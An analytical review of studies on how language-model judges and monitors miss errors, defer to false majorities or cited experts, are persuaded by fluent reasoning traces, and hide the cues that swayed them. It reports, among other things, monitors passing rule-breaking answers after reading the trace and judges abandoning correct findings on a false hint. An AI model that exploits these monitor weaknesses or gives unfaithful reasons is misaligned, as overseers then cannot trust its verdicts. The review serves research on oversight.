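An overseer can miss an error because it can't tell the bad step from a good one, which is a lack of *sensitivity*. It can also miss an error because it is too charitable, meaning it can tell the steps apart but its *threshold* for flagging one is too high. Telling an overseer to be stricter can correct the threshold, but if the problem is poor sensitivity, it will mostly lead to more objections to good steps.

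### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, has a standard way to separate the two. Suppose an overseer gives each step a suspicion score and flags every step above its threshold. The scores of sound steps form a bell curve. The scores of flawed steps form another of the same width, with a higher average. Sensitivity, written $d'$, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, and $c$ describes the threshold:

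$$d' = z(\text{detection rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(\text{detection rate}) + z(\text{false-alarm rate})\right]$$

The function $z$ converts a percentage into the point on a bell curve below which that percentage of the curve lies, measured in standard deviations from the average. So $z(50\%)$ is 0, $z(84\%)$ is about 1 and $z(16\%)$ is about −1. An overseer that guesses has a $d'$ of 0. An overseer that misses flawed steps at the same rate as it flags sound ones has a $c$ of 0. $c$ is positive if the overseer leans towards passing steps and negative if it leans towards flagging them.

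*C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) measured both rates. It used 450 maths solutions in which human annotators had approved every step. A language model rewrote one step near the middle of each solution so that it no longer followed, for instance by changing "add 19x" to "subtract 19x". A judge read the solution up to that step and decided whether the rewritten step followed, then did the same with the original step. The paper reports only the two rates, and the last two columns are calculated from them using the formulas.

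| Judge | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 2.66 | −0.07 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 2.15 | −0.54 |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 2.15 | +0.13 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 caught 12 percentage points more of the errors than GPT-4.1, but only because it objected more readily. It was no better at telling good steps from bad. o4-mini was more sensitive than both, by more than sampling error would explain, since each $d'$ is uncertain by about ±0.2. The tie between the other two is less certain because it relies on the bell-curve assumption, which can't be tested with one pair of hit and false-alarm rates. Mittal and Arike describe only o4-mini as optimised for reasoning, but it differs from the other models in many other ways.

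Half of the steps in this test were flawed. If only 5% were flawed, 1,000 steps would contain 50 errors. o4-mini would catch 46 of them but also flag 99 sound steps, so 32% of its flags would be right. For GPT-4.1, 28% would be right. DeepSeek-V3.1 would flag 281 sound steps, and 14% of its flags would be right.

Whether a threshold is too lenient depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let $p$ be the share of steps that are flawed, $M$ the cost of missing an error and $F$ the cost of a false alarm. Under the same bell-curve assumption, the threshold with the lowest total cost is

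$$c^* = \frac{1}{d'} \ln\frac{(1-p)\,F}{p\,M}$$

An overseer is too charitable if its $c$ is above $c^*$. Suppose again that 5% of steps are flawed. If a missed error is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, $c^*$ is 0.30 for an overseer with a $d'$ of 2.15, and both GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 are too strict. If it is 100 times as bad, $c^*$ is −0.77 and both are too charitable. DeepSeek-V3.1 catches 6 more errors per 1,000 steps than GPT-4.1 but raises 173 more false alarms, so it is the better choice of the two if a missed error is more than about 29 times as bad as a false alarm.

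### Whole solutions

False alarms are much more common when a judge reads a whole solution. Mittal and Arike also asked the judges to name the step that didn't follow in a complete solution, or to report that there was none. o4-mini flagged 40.4% of the solutions that human annotators had found sound, DeepSeek-V3.1 flagged 49.3% and GPT-4.1 flagged 54.9%. The annotators may have missed some real errors, but most of these flags are probably false alarms.

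A judge checking a whole solution has many chances to object, since the median solution has 13 steps. If o4-mini had checked 13 steps independently, with its earlier false-alarm rate of 10.4% on each, it would have flagged 76% of sound solutions. So the judges seem to have been less likely than before to object to any one step, even though they objected to a far larger share of solutions than of steps.

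The judges flagged between 88% and 94% of the flawed solutions, but they also flagged many sound ones. Sensitivity fell to about 1.8 for o4-mini, 1.2 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 1.1 for GPT-4.1. The judges named the right step in only 56% to 68% of flawed solutions, and on average they picked a step that came too early. False alarms on earlier, sound steps would produce that pattern.

### Harder mathematics

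On difficult proofs, overseers tend to make the opposite mistake. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 problems from recent olympiads and similar competitions. Mathematically trained annotators spent over 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps and found 42% of them wrong. They marked strictly, counting a step as wrong if it built on an earlier error or made a claim without enough justification.

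The team tested 29 verifiers, running the reasoning models at their highest effort. They report each verifier's balanced accuracy and an F1 calculated as in ProcessBench. These two numbers determine the detection and false-alarm rates, which in turn determine $d'$ and $c$.

| Verifier | Flawed steps caught | Sound steps flagged | $d'$ | $c$ | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.5% | 11.8% | 1.98 | +0.20 | 83.1 |
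| o4-mini | 52.3% | 2.5% | 2.02 | +0.95 | 68.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking on | 43.7% | 2.5% | 1.80 | +1.06 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 15.3% | 3.2% | 0.82 | +1.44 | 26.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.1% | 1.8% | 1.03 | +1.59 | 24.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 10.1% | 1.6% | 0.88 | +1.71 | 18.4 |

The three verifiers at the bottom of the table, none of them a reasoning model, passed nearly every step. They were both less sensitive and more lenient than the three above. Gemini and o4-mini, however, were about equally good at telling sound steps from flawed ones. The 15-point gap between their F1 scores comes almost entirely from o4-mini's greater leniency, so a stricter prompt might close much of it.

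GPT-4.1 and o4-mini had almost neutral thresholds when they judged single steps in C2-Faith, but they were very lenient here. A model's leniency therefore varies between tests. These two tests differ in several ways, including the prompt, and C2-Faith's errors are artificial and mostly easy to spot. A verifier that can barely follow a proof may pass whatever it can't refute.

The strict marking might exaggerate the leniency, because a verifier that flags the first error and then passes later steps that correctly build on it would look lenient. But that can't explain most of GPT-4.1's misses. Its scores for whole solutions imply that it flagged at least one step in only about 20% of the flawed solutions, compared with about 70% for o4-mini.

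Raising gpt-oss-120b from low to high reasoning effort increased its F1 from 61.5 to 74.6, and the same change increased the 20-billion-parameter version's F1 from 59.7 to 70.9. Taking a majority vote over up to 16 low-effort readings did not meaningfully improve the smaller model's score.

### Small models and specialised prompts

Checking proofs with a small model is cheaper, but small models let more errors through. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compared four open models, two from the gpt-oss family and two from Qwen3.5, with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model had to pass or fail olympiad-level proofs that human experts had graded. Balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for the smallest Qwen model to 87.7% for Gemini. When the models judged the same proof three times, the open models' verdicts agreed less often, by up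 to about 25 points.

Nearly all of the accuracy gap came from accepting flawed proofs. On average, the open models did this 13.3 points more often than the frontier models, while the two groups' rates of rejecting sound proofs differed by only 1.1 points. A more lenient threshold alone would also have reduced false alarms, so the open models must have been worse at telling flawed proofs from sound ones as well, at least with ordinary prompts.

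Naik and colleagues found two common ways in which verifiers accepted a flawed proof. Sometimes the verifier repeated the bad argument and accepted it. Other times it identified a missing justification, invented one, and passed the proof as if the proof had included it. This second, more charitable error requires some mathematical skill.

Asking verifiers to be strict in general didn't fix the problem. When one prompt made them check the proof step by step, most models accepted almost no flawed proofs but rejected many sound ones, and GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by 27.3 points.

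More specific prompts worked better. The researchers had a coding agent search for prompts that would help gpt-oss-120b find the errors in 140 flawed proofs. The agent settled on 12, each designed to make the verifier look for errors in a different way, and together they found nearly all of them. The strictest prompt found 108 on its own. Another has the model repair the proof and fail it if it needs any real repair, so the model's habit of filling gaps helps it find them.

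These prompts were too strict to use alone, with false-alarm rates as high as 37.3%. The final method therefore combines five verdicts from a general prompt with seven from specialised ones, and accepts a proof if at least eight of the 12 are favourable. This raised the open models' balanced accuracy by up to 9.1 points. The models accepted fewer flawed proofs and also raised fewer false alarms, so the method must have improved their ability to tell valid proofs from flawed ones and not just moved the threshold for acceptance. The open models evidently had some checking ability that general prompts didn't bring out, although using it took 12 calls for each proof.

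### Right answers reached by wrong steps

A correct final answer can make a bad step look harmless. In the apple problem, a model might write 240 − 36 = 214, then use 204 in the next line and get $102. A verifier that only has to decide whether the solution is right may well pass it. C2-Faith's flawed solutions are all like this, because the researchers changed one step and left the rest, including the answer, unchanged.

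Showing the judge a sound solution beside a flawed one removes the threshold from the problem, since the judge has to choose one of them. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation*, built 738 such pairs from questions about images. Both solutions reach the right answer, but one contains an inserted error: a misreading of the image, a logical fallacy, or an incidental slip such as a miscopied symbol. Two of the models had results with thinking off and on:

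| Inserted error | GLM-4.5V, off → on | GPT-5, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Misread image | 93.2% → 97.6% | 95.6% → 96.8% |
| Logical fallacy | 96.6% → 99.6% | 97.9% → 97.5% |
| Incidental slip | 68.3% → 99.2% | 80.2% → 82.1% |

In a forced choice between two options, sensitivity ($d'$) is $\sqrt{2}$ times $z$ of the accuracy. For incidental slips, thinking raised GLM's $d'$ from about 0.7 to 3.4, while GPT-5's barely changed. The comparison favours thinking somewhat, because the prompt required a verdict without any written reasoning, which left the non-thinking mode little room to check anything.

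These accuracies are high partly because the questions are easy and the judge can compare the two solutions line by line. An overseer usually sees only one. A practical remedy is to check the answer and the reasoning separately. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) first compared each final answer with the known one. To remove "incomplete or lucky solutions", they then had gpt-oss-120b check that every step followed from the problem, an earlier step or a standard fact. They tested the combined filter on 200 solutions by comparing its verdicts with GPT-5.4's and settling the disagreements by hand. The filter was right 93.5% of the time, but that figure doesn't separate missed flaws from false alarms, so it could still be lenient.

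### Missing premises

Overseers find omissions hardest to notice, because the lines before and after a missing premise may both be true, leaving no specific false statement to object to.

People have the same difficulty. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) had 800 participants read a model's reasoning about moral scenarios, each with an image and a text. The researchers had altered sound explanations in one of three ways: removing a critical premise or step, adding a contradiction, or adding an invented detail. Each participant read one explanation and reported whether it contained an error.

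| Change | Participants who reported an error | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | – |
| Missing premise or step | 39.4% | 0.7 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.5 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 1.4 |

The three values of $d'$, calculated from the published rates, use the same false-alarm rate, so the differences between them reflect how detectable each kind of error was. Missing premises were about half as detectable as the other two kinds. The six models that Park and colleagues tested showed the same pattern, catching between 30% and 68% of omissions and between 70% and 94% of contradictions. Repeating the question didn't help much. In a smaller test with five calls for each item, the model caught every contradiction every time but missed 58% of the omissions on all five calls.

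The wording of the prompt strongly affected both the model's sensitivity to omissions and its threshold for reporting them. Given a generic question about errors, the model caught 31% of omissions with a false-alarm rate of 20%. A prompt that listed the types of error made it better at finding omissions. It caught 79% with the same false-alarm rate, which raised $d'$ from 0.3 to 1.6. A third prompt, aimed specifically at omissions, mostly made the model more willing to report them. It caught 90% but also flagged half of the sound explanations, for a $d'$ of only 1.3.

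In moral reasoning, readers can reasonably disagree about whether an unstated premise is missing or just obvious. Mathematics has clearer standards, but overseers struggle there too. Mittal and Arike deleted between 10% and 70% of the steps from the middle part of their 450 solutions and asked the judges to rate completeness from 0 to 4. GPT-4.1, which could see the original solution and the deleted steps, produced reference ratings.

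| Steps deleted | Reference | o4-mini | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.47 | 3.75 | 3.82 | 3.90 |
| 30% | 3.06 | 3.63 | 3.74 | 3.86 |
| 50% | 2.44 | 3.26 | 3.39 | 3.67 |
| 70% | 2.17 | 2.91 | 2.95 | 3.29 |

All three judges were too generous at every level. o4-mini was the least generous, but it was only slightly ahead of GPT-4.1 at the last level. The references come from a model, so the exact size of the error is uncertain. Still, a judge that gives 3.29 out of 4 to a solution missing 70% of its middle steps is clearly not checking whether the argument is complete. DeepSeek-V3.1 most readily objected to individual steps but was the most generous about missing ones, so an overseer's strictness about one kind of error can be a poor guide to its strictness about another.

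Experts take missing justification seriously in real proofs. In one Hard2Verify solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general result after showing that it held at a single point. The annotators rejected the step, but ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, one of the better open verifiers, passed it without mentioning the gap. It also passed a proof by cases that left out a case.

### Whether reasoning training causes leniency

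The evidence links leniency much more to weak models than to reasoning training. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) provide the most useful results in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, where they ran some models with thinking both on and off. They took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and inserted errors, such as logical gaps and misapplied theorems, that should lose a certain number of points. Experts marked the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7.

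The researchers then had 20 models mark the solutions, counting versions with and without thinking separately. They measured agreement with a score that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and that penalises large disagreements most. Two experts scored 0.76 against each other, and every model scored below 0.70 against the experts' marks.

When given the official marking scheme and a reference solution, 18 of the 20 models gave higher marks on average than the experts. GPT-4o gave 3.1 points too many, close to awarding full marks to everything. Without them, 11 of the 14 models tested gave marks that were too low. Ospanov and colleagues suggest that a marking scheme leads small models to award points for anything that superficially resembles an item in it.

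Four models have results with thinking off and on. Gemini 2.5 Pro marked only with the scheme, and gave a little over 1 point too many in both modes. The other three marked both with and without the scheme. The table shows the average difference from the experts' marks, so a positive number means over-marking.

| Model | With marking scheme, off → on | Without, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +2.07 → +0.26 | −2.83 → −0.87 |
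| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +2.06 → −0.62 | −2.51 → −1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +1.35 → +1.18 | −0.42 → −0.61 |

Thinking did not raise Claude's marks in either setting, although it should have raised them in both if reasoning made graders more lenient. It lowered DeepSeek-V3.2's marks where they were too high and raised them where they were too low, which looks like better judgment rather than a shift in leniency. Agreement with the experts also improved for all three models in both settings. Small differences mean little with only 48 solutions to six problems, but DeepSeek-V3.2's marks changed by 1.8 points with the marking scheme, which is not a small difference.

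Like any test of thinking mode, this comparison can't rule out an effect of the training itself. The available comparisons between models suggest that any such effect makes them stricter. On the olympiad-level part of ProcessBench, QwQ-32B-Preview was stricter than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and passed far fewer of the sound solutions. In Hard2Verify's table, the most lenient verifiers were those without reasoning training, but they were also the weakest at mathematics.

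Reasoning training doesn't eliminate leniency either. With thinking on, Claude Sonnet 4 missed more than half of the flawed steps in Hard2Verify. In the olympiad study, Gemini 3 Pro over-marked by 1.4 points with the marking scheme and 1.6 without it. The gpt-oss models that accepted too many flawed proofs are also reasoning models.

Some of this leniency comes from the grading procedure rather than the model's knowledge. Ospanov and colleagues had a model write a justification for each possible mark from 0 to 7, then repeatedly rate how fair each one was, with more ratings for the promising marks. With this procedure, Gemini 3 Pro's over-marking fell from about 1.4 points to 0.3, and its agreement with the experts rose from 0.45 to 0.63. Qwen3.5-27B also agreed with the experts more, but its marks went from 1.7 points too high to 1.0 too low.

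## Being persuaded by reasoning that is wrong

An overseer may also accept a wrong answer because an argument persuaded it. The argument can come from the trace under review, as when a judge reads a fluent case for $107 and accepts it. It can also come from the judge's own thinking, when the judge picks up a hint about which answer to prefer and then finds reasons for that answer. In both cases the verdict is *rationalised*, meaning that its stated reasons would not have led to it on their own. Hiding the trace from the judge prevents the first problem but not the second.

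### When the trace persuades the judge

Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had models answer 500 questions from each of four datasets, two factual and two mathematical. Ten judges saw the answers with and without the answering models' reasoning traces. The judges had to reply without reasoning first, saying "certain" if they were sure an answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise.

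The table covers short factual questions answered by Qwen3-8B, which got 23.2% of them right. The percentages and the sensitivity $d'$ are calculated from the published rates, and each $d'$ is uncertain by about ±0.3.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, without → with trace | Right answers accepted | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 84% → 96% | 1.0 → 0.7 |
| GLM4-32B | 61% → 83% | 97% → 99% | 1.5 → 1.4 |
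| GLM4-Z1-32B | 19% → 57% | 75% → 85% | 1.5 → 0.9 |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 89% → 83% | 1.7 → 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 91% → 75% | 1.5 → 1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 91% → 56% | 1.9 → 1.6 |

The weaker judges, in the top three rows, accepted far more wrong answers when they could see the trace. In one example, the question was who the girl in Green Day's "21 Guns" video is. The trace names the wrong album for the song, then gives a consistent story about a woman who wasn't in the video. Tu and colleagues suggest that weak judges are persuaded by such traces because everything after the first error is coherent.

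The last column doesn't support their further conclusion that strong judges can use a trace to find errors. They base it on overall accuracy, which rose from 75.8% to 84.0% for Claude and from 63.4% to 76.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1. But both judges rejected more right answers as well as more wrong ones, and became no better at telling the two apart. Rejecting more answers raised their accuracy because more than three quarters of the answers were wrong. The instructions may have contributed to the rejections, since a careful judge could reasonably reply "uncertain" to a trace full of "maybe" and "I think".

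GLM4-Z1-32B is a reasoning model, and GLM4-32B is its matched non-reasoning counterpart. The reasoning model accepted fewer wrong answers both with and without the trace, but seeing the trace raised the share it accepted by 38 points, compared with 22 for GLM4-32B. On HotpotQA, where each question requires combining several facts, the rises were 37 and 24 points. This is some evidence that reasoning training makes a judge easier to persuade. However, the reasoning model had to answer at once, so it couldn't use what it learned in training, and the result may not hold for one that thinks first.

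Strong judges lost their resistance when the traces came from a stronger model. When DeepSeek-V3.1 supplied the answers and traces, GPT-4o accepted 17% of the wrong answers without seeing the trace and 87% when it saw the trace. Claude's rate rose from 12% to 63%, but it also rejected more right answers, and a change of threshold can't produce both effects. Its $d'$ fell from 2.6 to 0.4, which is close to guessing.

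A reasoning trace should help a judge that can't reason before ruling on a math answer, since it has little chance of checking the answer alone, but the trace can also lead it to accept more wrong answers. With traces, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the grade-school problems of GSM8K rose from 75.2% to 94.6%. However, it was then accepting 99% of the answers, and 94% of all the answers were right, so the gain is weak evidence that it could spot wrong ones. A fairer test used 70 right and 70 wrong answers to harder problems. With traces, the number of wrong answers accepted rose from 24 to 61 for Qwen3-14B and from 1 to 6 for GPT-4o, but fell from 49 to 38 for Claude.

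#### Fluency and factual errors

To find out what in a trace persuades a judge, Tu and colleagues interrupted its flow by inserting four true but irrelevant sentences at the start, such as one about how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. Qwen3-8B's pass rate on factual questions fell from 91.0% to 61.0%, and GPT-4o's from 48.6% to 18.4%. Making one of the sentences false lowered the rates further, to 58.8% and 13.4%. The interruption therefore lowered pass rates much more than the falsehood did, at least when the falsehood was unrelated to the question. Putting the true sentences at the end did less damage, with pass rates of 86.0% and 39.2%.

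About 45% of the answers in this test were right, but DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted only 1.0% of all answers after the interruption. The judges weren't becoming more discerning, since DeepSeek-V3.1 must have rejected nearly every right answer because of unrelated facts about the Earth and the human skeleton.

#### Ordinary explanations

Newer judges have the same weakness on questions about images. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed only the explanation that came with each answer. On average, the 14 judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers when there was no explanation, 29.7% when there was a plain justification, and 28.6% when there was a chain of thought. Arguments written with 41 persuasion techniques misled the judges no more than the plain justification did, with 29.9% of wrong answers rejected.

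The judges also rejected fewer right answers. Their average threshold shifted by about 0.4 towards accepting answers, while $d'$ barely changed. So these explanations mostly made judges more lenient, whereas DeepSeek-V3.1's traces made Tu and colleagues' judges worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Explanations with no content made the judges slightly stricter, and a trace from a different question made them much stricter. The judges were evidently responding to support for the particular answer, not just to the presence of an explanation.

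Being able to answer a question only partly protected judges from being misled by persuasive explanations. On a set of easy questions that the judges answered correctly 93.2% of the time, such explanations still cut the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%. Asking the judges to reason before giving a verdict didn't remove the effect, and telling them to solve the problem first helped some judges much more than others. Two of the most recent judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers with explanations than without, though explanations misled Luna on a second dataset.

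Wrong reasoning can also persuade models that monitor for rule-breaking rather than mistakes. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) found that a monitor shown the reasoning trace can pass an answer it would have flagged without it, and that larger reasoning monitors are not fully immune.

### When the judge's own thinking builds the case

*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* is the main study of the second problem. It compares DeepSeek-V3 with R1, and Llama 3.3 with R1-70b, which is Llama 3.3 trained on R1's outputs. GPT-4o is a third judge without reasoning training. The researchers tested the judges on four sets of answer pairs, where accuracy means choosing the answer the dataset prefers, and four sets of factual questions with ten options each. Each set had 100 items, and the results are averages of three runs.

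#### False majorities

The first test added a sentence supporting the wrong answer, such as "90% of people believe option A is better". The table shows by how many points this lowered accuracy on the answer pairs.

| Judge | Emerton | Orca | Python | Truthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 45 | 36 | 30 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36 | 17 | 16 | 13 |
| Llama 3.3 | 56 | 32 | 30 | 28 |
| R1-70b | 44 | 35 | 12 | 20 |
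| GPT-4o | 11 | 7 | 7 | 4 |

The researchers write that reasoning models "tend to be more vulnerable" to false majorities and show no improvement over ordinary ones, but their results suggest the opposite. R1's score fell less than V3's on all four sets, by an average of 12 points, and R1-70b's fell less than Llama's on three of the four. On Emerton, R1 fell from 73% to 37% and V3 from 70% to 25%, though with only 100 items, that 9-point difference could be chance. GPT-4o was by far the most resistant, so reasoning training is not the only way to get a judge that resists false majorities.

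False majorities did little harm on factual questions, lowering V3's accuracy by about 3 points on average and R1's by about 2. R1 stayed far more accurate than V3 in maths and chemistry, but it had started far ahead, so the gap reflects skill at the questions rather than resistance to pressure. R1's published results for history are identical to its results for psychology, and the same is true of R1-70b, so one subject's numbers may have been copied into the other's row.

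#### How R1 comes round to the majority

The researchers also looked at R1's thinking. In their example, the question is what a character called Corelli is passionate about. Both answers are music and romance, but answer A includes a remark that this is evident from the context. A is the wrong choice, but the prompt includes a claim that 90% of people prefer it.

R1 at first judges the answers independently, finding that they contain the same facts and deciding to compare them on completeness. It then takes the 90% figure as a sign that it has missed something. On a second look, it treats answer A's reference to context as a source of credibility and B as unsupported. It concludes that A is better substantiated, in line with the majority.

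The important step in the trace is R1's change of criteria. R1 never disputes a fact or makes an error that a checker could point to, and its final reasons would seem sound to someone who hadn't read the middle of the trace. But one example can't establish that the majority opinion caused the verdict. R1 already favored longer answers on BiasBench, and A is the longer answer, so R1 might have chosen it anyway. It can also be reasonable to give some weight to what 90% of people think, especially when two answers are nearly the same.

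#### Cited authorities

The next test gave the wrong answer a false endorsement, such as a statement from "Professor Johnson, a renowned history expert at Harvard University". The points lost on factual questions were:

| Judge | Maths | Chemistry | History | Psychology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 27 | 31 | 18 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3 | 13 | 17 | 12 |
| Llama 3.3 | 12 | 20 | 17 | 6 |
| R1-70b | 19 | 2 | 32 | 26 |
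| GPT-4o | 10 | 15 | −1 | 2 |

R1 resisted much better than V3 in maths and chemistry, where it can often work out the answer, but no better in history and psychology, where it has to recall it. On a question about the emancipation of the Russian serfs, R1 found evidence against the professor's answer, hesitated to contradict him, and finally chose his answer while admitting that it wasn't confident. A reader of R1's thinking could catch this open deference much more easily than the change of criteria in the Corelli example.

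R1-70b lost more accuracy than Llama in three subjects. In history, it lost 32 points and Llama lost 17. R1-70b was trained to imitate R1's traces, so it may have learned to reconsider without gaining R1's ability to reach a sound conclusion. But part of its large drop may be noise, because its accuracy on unaltered history questions also varied, from 75% in the majority test to 61% in this one and 53% in a later one.

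On answer pairs, fake citations barely reduced accuracy, and on Emerton they raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 14 points and R1's by 13. The researchers suggest that the citations prompted the models to check more closely. A simpler possibility is that adding a made-up reference to a short answer made the answer look worse.

#### Position and "wait, let me think"

The researchers report that reasoning models tend to choose whichever answer comes last. The table shows their accuracy when the right answer came first and when it came second.

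| Judge | Emerton | Orca | Python | Truthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39% → 93% | 59% → 91% | 61% → 93% | 59% → 79% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60% → 85% | 71% → 82% | 76% → 79% | 73% → 78% |
| R1-70b | 61% → 72% | 73% → 68% | 81% → 86% | 62% → 71% |
| GPT-4o | 84% → 70% | 73% → 69% | 82% → 76% | 69% → 76% |

V3, a non-reasoning model, has by far the strongest preference for the second answer. Its accuracy changed by 34.5 points on average, compared with 11 for R1. If reasoning training had any effect in this pair, it reduced the bias.

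The researchers think reasoning models treat the later answer as the more considered one because these models learn from text in which deliberation comes before the conclusion. To test this, they inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two answers. The DeepSeek judges then favoured the second answer more strongly, an effect the researchers call *superficial reflection bias*.

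The effect could matter in practice, because reasoning models' traces contain many such phrases and a writer can easily add them. But V3 showed it too, and the test covered only DeepSeek-family models, so there is no good reason to attribute it to reasoning training. The test also needs a control, because a neutral phrase of the same length, such as "here is the next answer", might have drawn just as much attention to the second answer. When the researchers moved the right option to the end of a ten-option list, V3's accuracy fell from 62% to 50% in maths and from 57% to 37% in chemistry. Its accuracy should have risen if it treated the last thing it read as a conclusion.

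Irrelevant sentences also made the judges less accurate. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the right answer "will go hiking this weekend", V3's accuracy on Emerton fell from 70% to 40% and R1's from 68% to 56%. R1 was more robust than V3 in this test, as it was in the tests of false majorities and position. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) similarly reports that models resist persuasion better with thinking on than off.

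### Warnings, worked examples and self-reflection

The researchers tried three remedies on the Truthy pairs and the chemistry questions. A *targeted prompt* warned the judge about each bias by name. A *self-reflection prompt* told it to check its reasoning for bias without naming any. *Worked examples* showed five cases in which a judge correctly ignored the misleading cue. The average accuracy of the five judges was:

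| Condition | False majority, Truthy | False majority, chemistry | Authority, Truthy | Authority, chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 64% | 50% | 65% | 55% |
| Cue, no remedy | 47% | 50% | 64% | 39% |
| Targeted prompt | 66% | 48% | 66% | 53% |
| Self-reflection prompt | 57% | 58% | 65% | 55% |
| Worked examples | 74% | 54% | 78% | 51% |

The targeted prompt undid the damage from false majorities on Truthy, and both prompts undid nearly all of the damage from authorities in chemistry. None of the remedies reduced the effect of position much, with average changes ranging from −5 to +4 points.

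Worked examples look best on Truthy, but they raised accuracy 10 to 13 points above what it was without any cue, which removing a bias can't do. The crowd and the experts were wrong every time, in both the worked examples and the test, so a judge could score well by learning to pick whichever answer they opposed. That rule would fail whenever they were right. Even more strangely, Llama scored 81% on chemistry questions with a false majority when given worked examples, against 35% on the unaltered questions.

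In chemistry, self-reflection helped reasoning models about as much as ordinary ones, although the paper also presents it as particularly effective for reasoning models. It raised the two reasoning models' accuracy by an average of 7.5 points against false majorities and 15.5 against authorities, compared with 7.7 and 16 for the three ordinary models.

### Judges that can check the facts

Agents now judge other agents' work using tools to inspect files, query databases and run tests. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these tools protect judges from a false hint. Four judges assessed completed tasks from five datasets, three times without a hint and three times with a note saying that an expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. With the note, the judges reversed up to 40% of the verdicts they had got right without it.

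In one case, the agent had to move 200 rows into a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived, then deferred to the expert and marked the work as failed. Brown and colleagues had a panel of models compare each overturned verdict with the same judge's run without the note, and attributed 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's harmful reversals and 75% of Claude Opus's to this pattern, in which the judge investigates, reaches the right conclusion and then abandons it. The two open-weight judges more often stopped investigating too early or invented evidence.

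The Claude judges were also more likely to give in on runs where they had investigated for longer. The longer investigation may not be the cause, since difficult cases take longer to check and also leave more room for doubt. Still, the pattern suggests that telling these judges to investigate more won't be enough.

A one-line instruction not to defer to earlier reviews cut Sonnet's harmful reversals from 18% to 5%, but the share of wrong verdicts that an earlier review corrected also fell, from 30% to 12%. Brown and colleagues judged that only about a third of such corrections came from better investigation, so much of the lost benefit was luck. This comparison is fairer than one in which the earlier review is always wrong, because it includes what a judge loses by ignoring earlier reviews.

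### Whether the thinking shows what moved the verdict

R1's thinking included the 90% figure in the Corelli example, so a person reading it could have discounted the verdict. Ordinary judges' explanations often contain no such clue. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) labelled one of two texts as written in 1950 and the other in 2025, then swapped the labels. On factual questions, the swap shifted GPT-4o's rate of choosing the first text by 30 percentage points, but the dates never appeared in its stated reasons. On creative writing, Claude 3 Haiku's rate shifted by 71 points, and its reasons didn't include the dates either. The dates did appear in 57% of Qwen3-235B's reasons on the factual questions, but they still influenced its choices.

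Reasoning models seem to disclose more often what influenced their answers. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) tested models on answering multiple-choice questions, not on judging other models' reasoning. It measured how often, when a hint changed a model's answer, the reasoning mentioned the hint's influence. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, the rate was 59% for R1 and 7% for V3, a non-reasoning model. When the hint was a long argument for one option, which is closer to what an overseer reads, R1's rate was only 34%. When a user asked "Are you sure?", every model's rate was close to zero. R1's reasoning is therefore worth reading, but a trace that doesn't mention a hint is weak evidence that the hint had no effect.

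Even if a judge admits that a hint influenced it, the admission may not explain how the verdict changed. The hint might have changed the verdict directly, with the judge adding arguments afterwards, or it might have led the judge to new arguments that then changed the verdict. An experiment could distinguish between these possibilities.

The judge would first assess each pair many times with no hint, with a hint for A, with a hint for B, and with a neutral sentence of the same length. The runs without a hint and with the neutral sentence show how much verdicts vary anyway. The influence of the hint is

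$$P(\text{chooses A} \mid \text{hint for A}) - P(\text{chooses A} \mid \text{hint for B})$$

The researchers would then cut off the judge's thinking at successive points and ask for an immediate verdict each time. If the verdict changes as soon as the judge reads the hint, before any new argument appears, the later arguments are rationalisation. If it changes only after the judge has revised its criteria, those arguments probably helped change the verdict.

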